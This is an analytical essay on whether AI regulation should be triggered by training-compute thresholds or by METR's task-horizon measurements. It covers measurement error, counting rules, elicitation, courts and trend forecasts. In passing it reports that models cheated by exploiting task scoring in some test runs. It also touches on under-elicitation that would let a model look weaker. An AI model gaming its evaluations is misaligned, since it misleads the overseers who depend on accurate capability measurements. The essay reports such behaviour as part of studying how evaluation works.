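**Suite and scoring.** METR looked for faulty tasks only among those the model had failed, so excluding them was bound to raise the estimate. A statute should require testers to check tasks before they see any results. The cheating rule affected only 14 of 385 runs, in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. A few long tasks can affect the estimate just as much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks one to two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

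The statute would also have to specify which versions of the task suite and the analysis to use. METR's larger suite changed the estimate for GPT-5 considerably, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements.

**Domain.** A statute would need to name one domain or set a separate threshold for each, because horizons differ too much between domains for an average to make much sense. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes on screen-based tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

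A legal trigger would have to set rules for the scaffold and the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process in one attempt. OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave a much lower horizon than METR's, probably because OpenAI designed it for a different way of working. A developer free to choose the scaffold could therefore get a low result without acting dishonestly. The token budget mattered less in this case, as METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Any fixed number would soon look arbitrary, so a statute could instead require a budget large enough that increasing it would barely change the horizon.

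A legal trigger would have to specify who runs the test. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a low result, but may not know how to get the model to perform at its best. METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and did not verify this. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but cautions against treating the arrangement as formal oversight. A statute could entitle the tester to use the developer's best tools and to report to the regulator without the developer's approval.

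**Human times.** If METR used the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean, its task lengths would rise by about 25%, and horizons by a similar amount. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would raise task lengths further. Hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to do the tasks would shorten them. Most of METR's longer tasks have only an estimated human time, so a high threshold would depend heavily on expert guesses.

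### The choice of success rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to see what a stricter success rate does to a horizon. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time that a task requires. This would happen if tasks consisted of many small steps and a mistake at any step ruined the whole attempt. An agent's success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and its 50% horizon, written T₅₀, is its half-life:

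S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Solving the equation for the horizon at any success rate p gives:

T(p) = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. You can check this without logarithms, because three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. For p = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

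The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, based on its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, but METR's November report gives 26 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was also shorter than predicted, at 15 minutes rather than 19. Noise could explain gaps of this size, since METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 9 to 80 minutes. But there is also reason to expect a shortfall, because some tasks are probably harder for an AI than others of the same length, as Ord notes. The harder tasks pull the average success rate below 80% at short task lengths, while the easier ones keep it above 50% until tasks are much longer. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks of around two hours fit this explanation.

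Ord found that his curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. GPT-5's 99% horizon is two minutes on Ord's curve and half a minute on METR's.

A threshold of eight hours at 80% success would be equivalent to a 50% horizon of 25 hours on Ord's model, or 42 hours at the ratio METR measured for GPT-5. Eight hours at 99% would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, more than three months of full-time work. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to early 2025, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With a doubling time of four months, the delays would be roughly six months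 and two years.

The 50% horizon is easier to measure reliably than the 80% or 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The 80% horizon can fall when a model improves. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so progress on long tasks that the model usually fails can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A law that used the 80% horizon as its trigger might therefore stop covering a model because it had become more capable.

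No single success rate suits every danger. A hacker who can try repeatedly and tell when an attack has worked may need only one success in ten, the rate that Anthropic used for Claude 3. A model trying to hide from the police would need to be far more reliable. The 50% horizon is a sensible default mainly because testers can estimate it best.

### Estimate or confidence bound

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A law with an eight-hour threshold would cover the model if it used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. If the law required the lower end to exceed eight hours, and the interval kept the same proportions, it would not cover a model until the central estimate reached about 21 hours.

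Legislators would in effect be deciding who bears the burden of poor measurement. Using the lower end of the estimated range would let developers benefit from small, noisy task suites. Using the upper end would catch more harmless models, but would give developers a reason to pay for better tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly put the burden on the developer by requiring the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

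### A sample clause

A workable clause might read as follows, with eight hours as a placeholder that lies well within the range METR can measure:

> A model is covered if its 50% task horizon for software work is eight hours or more. A tester appointed by the Agency measures the horizon on the version of the task suite that the Agency has adopted when testing begins. Cheating counts as failure. The tester tries both the developer's scaffold and the Agency's and uses the higher result. The token budget must be large enough that doubling it would raise the horizon by less than 10%. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times that at least three skilled professionals, new to the project, took to complete it. If the estimate is below eight hours but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is eight hours or more, the developer must either accept coverage or pay for a second test on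 additional tasks. After a second test, the combined estimate from both tests determines whether the model is covered.

Lawyers would probably challenge the task suite first. The Agency would have to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, and developers would object that they could not know in advance whether the law applied. They could also object that a new version of the suite might bring an unchanged model into scope. The Agency could partly answer these objections by publishing the results of well-known models on each new version. It should also adopt each version itself, because a law that automatically followed METR's updates would be open to the objection that a private organisation was deciding whom the law covered.

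The clause is also weak because it covers only two scaffolds, and a customer might later build a third that raises the model's task horizon above eight hours. The Agency could use the wording of Executive Order 14110 and include models that someone could "easily" modify to reach the threshold, but this would lead to litigation over what counts as easy.

A developer just above the threshold would have the most to gain from disputing the human completion times. It could hire its own professionals and argue that the Agency's were slow. If the developer's professionals finished every task in 20% less time, a nine-hour horizon would fall to 7.2 hours, and the court would have to decide which group's times to use.

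## How hard is each to measure, and when is the number available?

Training compute is harder to dispute than task horizon, because the developer has to work out roughly how many operations a training run will need before it can book the chips. Task horizon depends on how fast a typical engineer works, which a developer and a regulator could argue about for months. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds relies heavily on the argument that a first filter has to use a number that is easy to get and available early, which in 2024 ruled out capability tests.

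### Counting training compute

Heim and Koessler think training compute meets their criteria for a metric well enough to serve as a first filter. They argue that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning the developer's secrets. They also argue that it is hard to evade, because using less compute usually produces a weaker model.

They concede that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but don't think the details matter much, because the compute used in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 6% in under three weeks, which is about the difference between the two counts for Llama 3.1 405B.

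Heim and Koessler make a similar argument for counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, which equals about five weeks of growth in training compute. They also point out that research linking compute to performance deals with pre-training, and that developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep recounting the compute. The 14% figure is from 2024, and long reinforcement learning runs can make the share much higher.

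The harder problem is deciding what to count. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators count, by default, all computation that contributes directly to updating the released model's parameters, and then list exceptions. This rule is easy to apply to a model that one company trains from scratch in a single run, but harder to apply when other models have contributed.

Take synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on a trillion tokens that a large model wrote. The large model has 100 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text took:

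2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The small model's total is 2.2 × 10^24 if the regulator counts the compute used to write its training text, which is well below the EU's threshold. Also counting the training of the large model that wrote the text raises the total to 5.2 × 10^25, well above the threshold. That is a factor of about 24, far more than any error in the arithmetic. The AI Act's preamble mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. Leaving that training out seems the only workable reading, since otherwise almost any small model that learned from a leading model's text would fall in the upper tier.

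Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly. Most of the computation can go into the attempts, and it is the same kind the model does when it answers a user. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a case study. Under their general rule, it seems natural to count the computation used to play the games, because the program had nothing else to learn from. If the grader is itself an AI model, the regulator also has to decide whether to count the grader's computation.

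A regulator can count the same operations twice when developers reuse models. Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model appears to have taken 1.2 × 10^25. But if both began as copies of one base model that took 5 × 10^24, the developer performed only 7 × 10^24 operations in all, and the merged model is under the EU's threshold. Frequent updates can also push a model over the threshold. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 and gains 10^24 with every update crosses it at the third update, unless the law treats each update as a new model and restarts the count. Erben and colleagues note that new models are increasingly hard to tell from modified ones, particularly in OpenAI's range.

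Complex model designs are mostly a problem for the formula C = 6ND, which assumes that every token passes through the same number of parameters. A model with separate parts for text, images and sound needs a separate count for each part. The hardware method avoids this but requires knowing the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a wrong assumption could double or halve the estimate.

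Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence for their guidance. The Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details of its training methods and how it divided its compute. The rest of the guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with company staff, and they think they would have recommended something different a year earlier. That is a good reason to put only the threshold in the law and the counting rules in guidance that a regulator can revise.

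Once the rules are settled, a developer's own figure for training compute should be accurate to within several per cent. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run has to guess the utilisation. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, so a guess of 35% could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

Regulators can still catch a badly wrong declaration by comparing the two methods. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP based on its model's design, and its cloud provider's records show 10,000 H100s running for 60 days. At their 16-bit peak, those chips could have done 5.2 × 10^25 operations, so the declared figure implies a utilisation of about 15%, low enough for the regulator to ask what else the chips were doing. There may be a legitimate explanation, such as failed experiments that the law doesn't count. The provider can supply these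 records without seeing the model. If a company owns its chips, the regulator would need a right to inspect the company's logs instead.

This comparison only works for training runs the regulator knows about. Erben and colleagues discuss finding undeclared runs by monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator would need neither measure for an honest developer that had misread the rules, and deliberate misreporting is a separate problem.

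Erben and colleagues propose that developers should notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. By then a developer has chosen the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of chips, so it can calculate the total compute. Plans change, however, and Erben and colleagues want more clarity about how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold before it has to notify. Without that, a developer with a plan for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and an option to extend the run could argue that it didn't know it would exceed the threshold. A regulator could avoid that argument by requiring notice of any plan above, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of those models would never cross the threshold, but their developers could withdraw the notice with a letter.

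### Measuring a task horizon

Measuring a task horizon requires a working model and takes weeks. METR begins by arranging access and learning how the model behaves. For an open-weight model, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because most of the tasks are secret. METR then tries to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. It does this on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's skill. The practice tasks are separate from the test tasks, so METR can't accidentally tune the set-up to the test.

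METR then starts the test, which it says involves about 1,000 runs in total, although six runs on each of the 228 tasks in its January suite would be nearer 1,400. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It then uses software and staff to look for runs in which the model cheated, has several people review the suspicious ones, and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

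One or two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to train a leading model. Staffing may be a tighter limit than time. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of May it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. As a non-profit, METR can skip a model when it is busy, but an agency applying a legal trigger would have to test every model that might be near the threshold, including those from little-known companies.

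Timing how long humans take to complete the tasks is probably the largest expense. If an agency wanted 30 tasks that each take a professional 40 hours, with three successful attempts at each, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work. That is about two years of work for one person, and would cost $360,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, plus the cost of failed attempts. This is small compared with the roughly $14 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, and the same times can be used for every model. But the agency would have to find professionals willing to spend a week on an artificial task, and repeat the process with new tasks whenever the old ones became too easy for models.

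METR added longer tasks to its suite in January 2026, but only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks over eight hours had measured human times. Within weeks, METR (2026) reported that the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were succeeding on most of it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it was very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range.

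The upper end of that interval is so high because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model fails few of the longest tasks, the data would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours reflects this problem.

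This ceiling matters less to a regulator than to a forecaster, because a regulator applying a four-hour threshold doesn't need to know whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 60.

METR published a second-generation task suite on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that would take people about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.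 A 40-hour week is more than three times the spring estimate for Opus 4.6.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reported that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but they would make a legal test slower and easier to dispute. People have to grade the work and a developer can challenge their judgment, whereas a program gives the same work the same score every time.

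### How large the errors are

In March 2026 METR examined how its modelling choices affected its estimates. It had already corrected a statistical mistake that inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. The choice of tasks was still the largest source of uncertainty it could measure, often a factor of two in either direction. Replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

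Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive case, because its time horizon was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. METR's standard method gave a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public problems about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Under a law with an eight-hour threshold, whether the model was covered would have depended on those few problems.

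METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it takes longer to fall to 50%, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to correct this. A model could therefore be covered by a horizon threshold because it had failed some three-minute tasks.

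Nguyen and Fithian's findings about the curve are more reassuring. Their alternative moved some weaker AIs' horizons outside METR's confidence intervals but hardly changed the fit for the strongest ones. They also found that repeated runs of a task provide less information than they seem to. If runs were independent, METR's method would predict that an AI gets the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. An agency with a fixed budget should therefore spend on more tasks before more runs per task.

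The 80% horizon is much less reliable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstates it by roughly a factor of ten, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's alternative curves raised it by up to a factor of two. METR has called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". Experts disagree even about whether the estimate is too high or too low, so they can't give a court much help.

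METR is least sure about the human times. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks in the January suite as relying on an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid measured time. From tasks with several successful attempts, METR calculated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For estimated times, the factor is four. This noise tends to exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if somebody overestimated its length. METR's rough correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

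ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how uncertainty in human times affects the horizons. Random error widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Systematic error, which affects every task in the same direction, had the largest effect. If METR's professionals were all slower than typical professionals by as much as one person commonly differs from another, every horizon would be too long by a factor of 2.3, or too short by the same factor if they were all that much faster.

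The error is probably smaller than a factor of 2.3, because an error that large would require the whole group to be unusual in the same way. That could happen, though, since METR recruits its professionals by similar routes. Hiring more people in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

What would such an error do to a trigger? With a doubling every 3.6 months, leading models improve by a factor of 2.3 in:

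3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 3.6 × 1.2 ≈ 4.3 months

So the trigger would take effect about four months early or late. If the professionals were too slow, a model with a measured horizon of eight hours would have a true horizon of about three and a half hours, and the law would apply to it too early. Being four months late is more serious. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a company could release one or two leading models before the law applied. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, the same error would shift the trigger by more than eight months.

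We can use the same conversion to compare errors in the two measures. The table assumes that the training compute of leading models still quadruples every year, as it did when Heim and Koessler wrote.

| Source of error | Size | Equivalent progress by leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: formula instead of a detailed count | about 6% | under 3 weeks |
| Compute: leaving out fine-tuning worth 14% of pre-training | 14% | 5 weeks |
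| Compute: an outsider's guess at utilisation | 1.7 times either way | nearly 5 months |
| Horizon: failed human attempts | 28% to 47% | 1 to 2 months |
| Horizon: choice of curve | up to 35% lower | about 2 months |
| Horizon: choice of tasks | often 2 times either way | 3.6 months |
| Horizon: all human times too long or too short | 2.3 times either way | about 4 months |

Compute can be measured much more precisely than task horizon if the developer supplies its records and the rules are clear. If an outsider has to estimate compute from hardware, the result is no more precise than a horizon test. The table's two figures for a developer's count also exclude the uncertainty from an unsettled definition. In the synthetic-data example, the definition changes the count by a factor of 24, which would equal more than two years of growth in training compute.

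### Early notice, outside testers and courts

Training compute can trigger duties that task horizon can't, because the compute figure is available earlier. A regulator that learns of a training run when the developer commits the chips can require good security before there is a model to steal. By the time anyone can test the horizon, the model exists and the company's staff may already be using it. The horizon is still available early enough to trigger duties that apply at release, such as publishing a safety report, as long as the developer has to wait for the result before releasing the model.

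Developers could measure the horizon sooner by testing unfinished versions during training. But a model may use tools poorly before post-training, which would make its measured horizon shorter than the finished model's. Developers could also forecast the horizon from the trend across earlier models. A forecast might justify asking for a notice, but it would be a weak basis for more burdensome requirements.

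Both measures depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer counts the training compute, and the regulator audits the count. An outside tester can measure the task horizon, but needs the model, the developer's best scaffold and advice on how to use it. Even a tester with generous access may not be able to publish its evidence. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

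METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. That is enough for a voluntary assessment, but for a legal trigger, the agency and any court hearing an appeal would need to see everything, while keeping it confidential from the company's rivals. Compute records would need the same treatment because they show how a company divides its resources.

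A court dispute about compute would mostly concern what the law counts as training compute. Judges are used to questions like that, and the answer would settle later cases too. Once the court had decided, two competent experts with the same logs should calculate nearly the same total. In a dispute about task horizon, experts could use the same test runs of Opus 4.6 and defend either 12 hours or 5 hours. METR got the 5-hour figure by leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise in the human task times.

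Legislators could limit this by making the result of a prescribed test the legal standard. Drink-driving laws often work that way. The legal limit is a reading on an approved device, and a driver can argue that the police used the device wrongly but not that a different device would have been fairer. Developers would still have reason to contest close results. If a horizon may be wrong by a factor of 2.3, every measurement between about 3.5 and 18 hours is open to dispute under an eight-hour threshold. Leading models would take almost nine months to pass through that range. Under a compute threshold, with a developer's count accurate to 6%, they would pass through the disputed range in about a month.

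Appeals can also take longer than a model stays on the market. When METR introduced its January suite, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed major changes to the scaffold. A court that wanted a new test two years after a decision might have no model to run it on. The agency would have to require developers to keep a working copy of each tested model, with its scaffold, until the time for appeals had passed. With a compute trigger, developers would only have to keep their logs.

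## Does a fixed threshold keep its meaning as algorithms improve?

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can become outdated in two ways that call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so models that the law was meant to cover start to fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Developers also buy more chips every year, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms don't help a model stay below a task-horizon threshold, but the number of models that exceed it grows very quickly.

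### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every H months. After t months, a developer needs:

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t / H)

If H is eight months, the compute needed to match a given model halves three times in two years. A developer could then match a model that was at the threshold two years earlier with one eighth of the compute, which for the EU's threshold is 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Over three years, the compute needed would halve four and a half times, so matching a 10^25 FLOP model from that time would now take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $600,000 of rented chip time.

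The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares it with two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year, a halving every seven and a half months, from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The three figures are close but measure slightly different things. Epoch AI fitted a formula to the losses of published models and left out everything after pre-training, whereas prices reflect anything that makes a given level of performance cheaper.

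In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were nearly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times over six years. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same performance halves every 13 months.

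That is much slower than eight months, but 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the EU's threshold. Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from carefully filtered text because they have capacity to spare. They also note that much research on model design went into making very large training runs possible, and that benefit can't be measured in a small run.

Some techniques improve efficiency much more for large models than for small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, which might improve efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. If the gain grew smoothly between those sizes, a developer using the technique would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to match a 10^25 model built without it. The saving is 3.5 times instead of 4 because the matching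 model is smaller and benefits less. This difference is minor for one technique, but it could be large after several years of such techniques, because the matching model is then far below the threshold.

Davidson guesses that AI companies calculate their gains at the frontier, by working out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to equal this year's best model. For example, if a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, the gain is about threefold. A regulator instead needs to know how little compute this year's methods need to equal a model that stood at the threshold when the law was written. If gains depend heavily on scale, the companies' figures will overstate how fast the threshold erodes.

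It is hard to determine from outside the AI companies how much algorithmic improvements change what a fixed threshold means. Gundlach and colleagues tested the contribution of six techniques. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the most advanced models with published methods, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use at least ten other techniques that the experiments left out.

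The threshold may also erode faster than an eight-month halving time implies, because a developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on text from a stronger model. One analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates a sixtyfold yearly gain for such developers. A comment under it calls this an overestimate, and the figures for some individual capability levels imply that the compute needed falls 16- to 26-fold a year. Even a 16-fold drop would mean a halving every three months. If the halving time is between three months and Patel and Han's 13, the compute needed after two years could be anything from 1/256 to more than a quarter of the original. Eight months is a sensible middle figure for an example, but given this range it would be a poor choice for a statute.

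### What OpenAI's loss data can show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or prediction error, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

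If better algorithms caused all of the recent drop in loss, compute thresholds have been eroding much faster since February. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, which a compute threshold already counts. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't separate the two causes. Separating them would require the training compute of each model, or the results of training small models with the old and the new methods.

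The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research and a lot of unused computing capacity within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this is the full explanation, but thinks METR should have included it as the default, which any alternative would have to improve on.

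The pattern in the data fits gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that the big improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If OpenAI's gains from 2024 and 2025 arrived late and all at once, the average over the whole period is a better measure of algorithmic progress than the steep part. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may distort the older figures, and that the test sample was small.

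METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Techkoll also reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), and Techkoll describes its acceleration as less clear than OpenAI's. OpenAI's base models improved suddenly in 2026, but nobody can derive a new halving time from that.

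### Why ever more models cross a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They started with the world's total AI compute, which they assumed will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold) and an estimate from an analysis of chip supply (3.4-fold), which they trusted more. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

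Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, or 90% of the training compute in the dataset. If those models averaged 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, there would have been about six. They repeated this kind of calculation for each future year. The result depends on the largest run's share of the total. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, they drew that share at random from between 5% and 50%. They adjusted the share for the forecast because they expect more developers to train models at the largest scale.

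Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). They expect each year to add more models than the one before.

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and two trained with more than 10^26, the American one. To reach Kumar and Manning's median forecasts at a steady rate, the first count would have to grow by about 60% a year and the second 2.7-fold a year. That would put them at roughly 64 and 10 in December 2026, so higher counts in Epoch AI's database at that point would suggest that the forecast is too low. Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low, because the database they used leaves out models that nobody considered notable.

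In April 2025, only one in 15 of the models above the EU's threshold was also above California's. On this forecast, that share would rise to about half by the end of 2028, so the two thresholds would differ less in which models they cover.

The number of models a regulator has to deal with will differ from both counts. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU or the United States, and the AI Act may not cover image and video generators. Companies that modify other people's models could add to the number.

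Falling costs drive part of the growth. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that developers can shorten training without reducing its FLOP, for example by keeping their chips busier. Such gains don't weaken the threshold, since training the model still takes 10^25 operations, but they let more companies afford that much compute.

### What happens to a threshold of eight hours

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours can do roughly the same software work in 2028 as in 2026, whatever algorithms its developer used, as long as the test stays the same. When METR adopted a new task suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon changed by more than half, although the model was the same. The human times could also change. Professionals now do much of their work with AI, and if the people timed on new tasks could use it, the same tasks would count as shorter. A law would have to fix which tools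 those people may use.

The number of models above eight hours is another matter. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which is 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, put the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. Its author expected a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much compute that companies could no longer scale it up quickly. The latest reported figure, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet. It implies growth of:

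2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

Progress also sped up on other measures, though not always by as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own capability index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

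The doubling time is also much better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that affects all the human times equally shifts every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

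Claude Opus 4.5 had a task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. If that doubled every 3.6 months, the leading models would reach eight hours in less than three months and 48 hours after a year. Opus 4.6 was past eight hours in February 2026, and the best models had reportedly reached about 40 hours by November 2026. A law with an eight-hour threshold, adopted when Opus 4.5 came out, would have covered no models at first and every leading model by spring.

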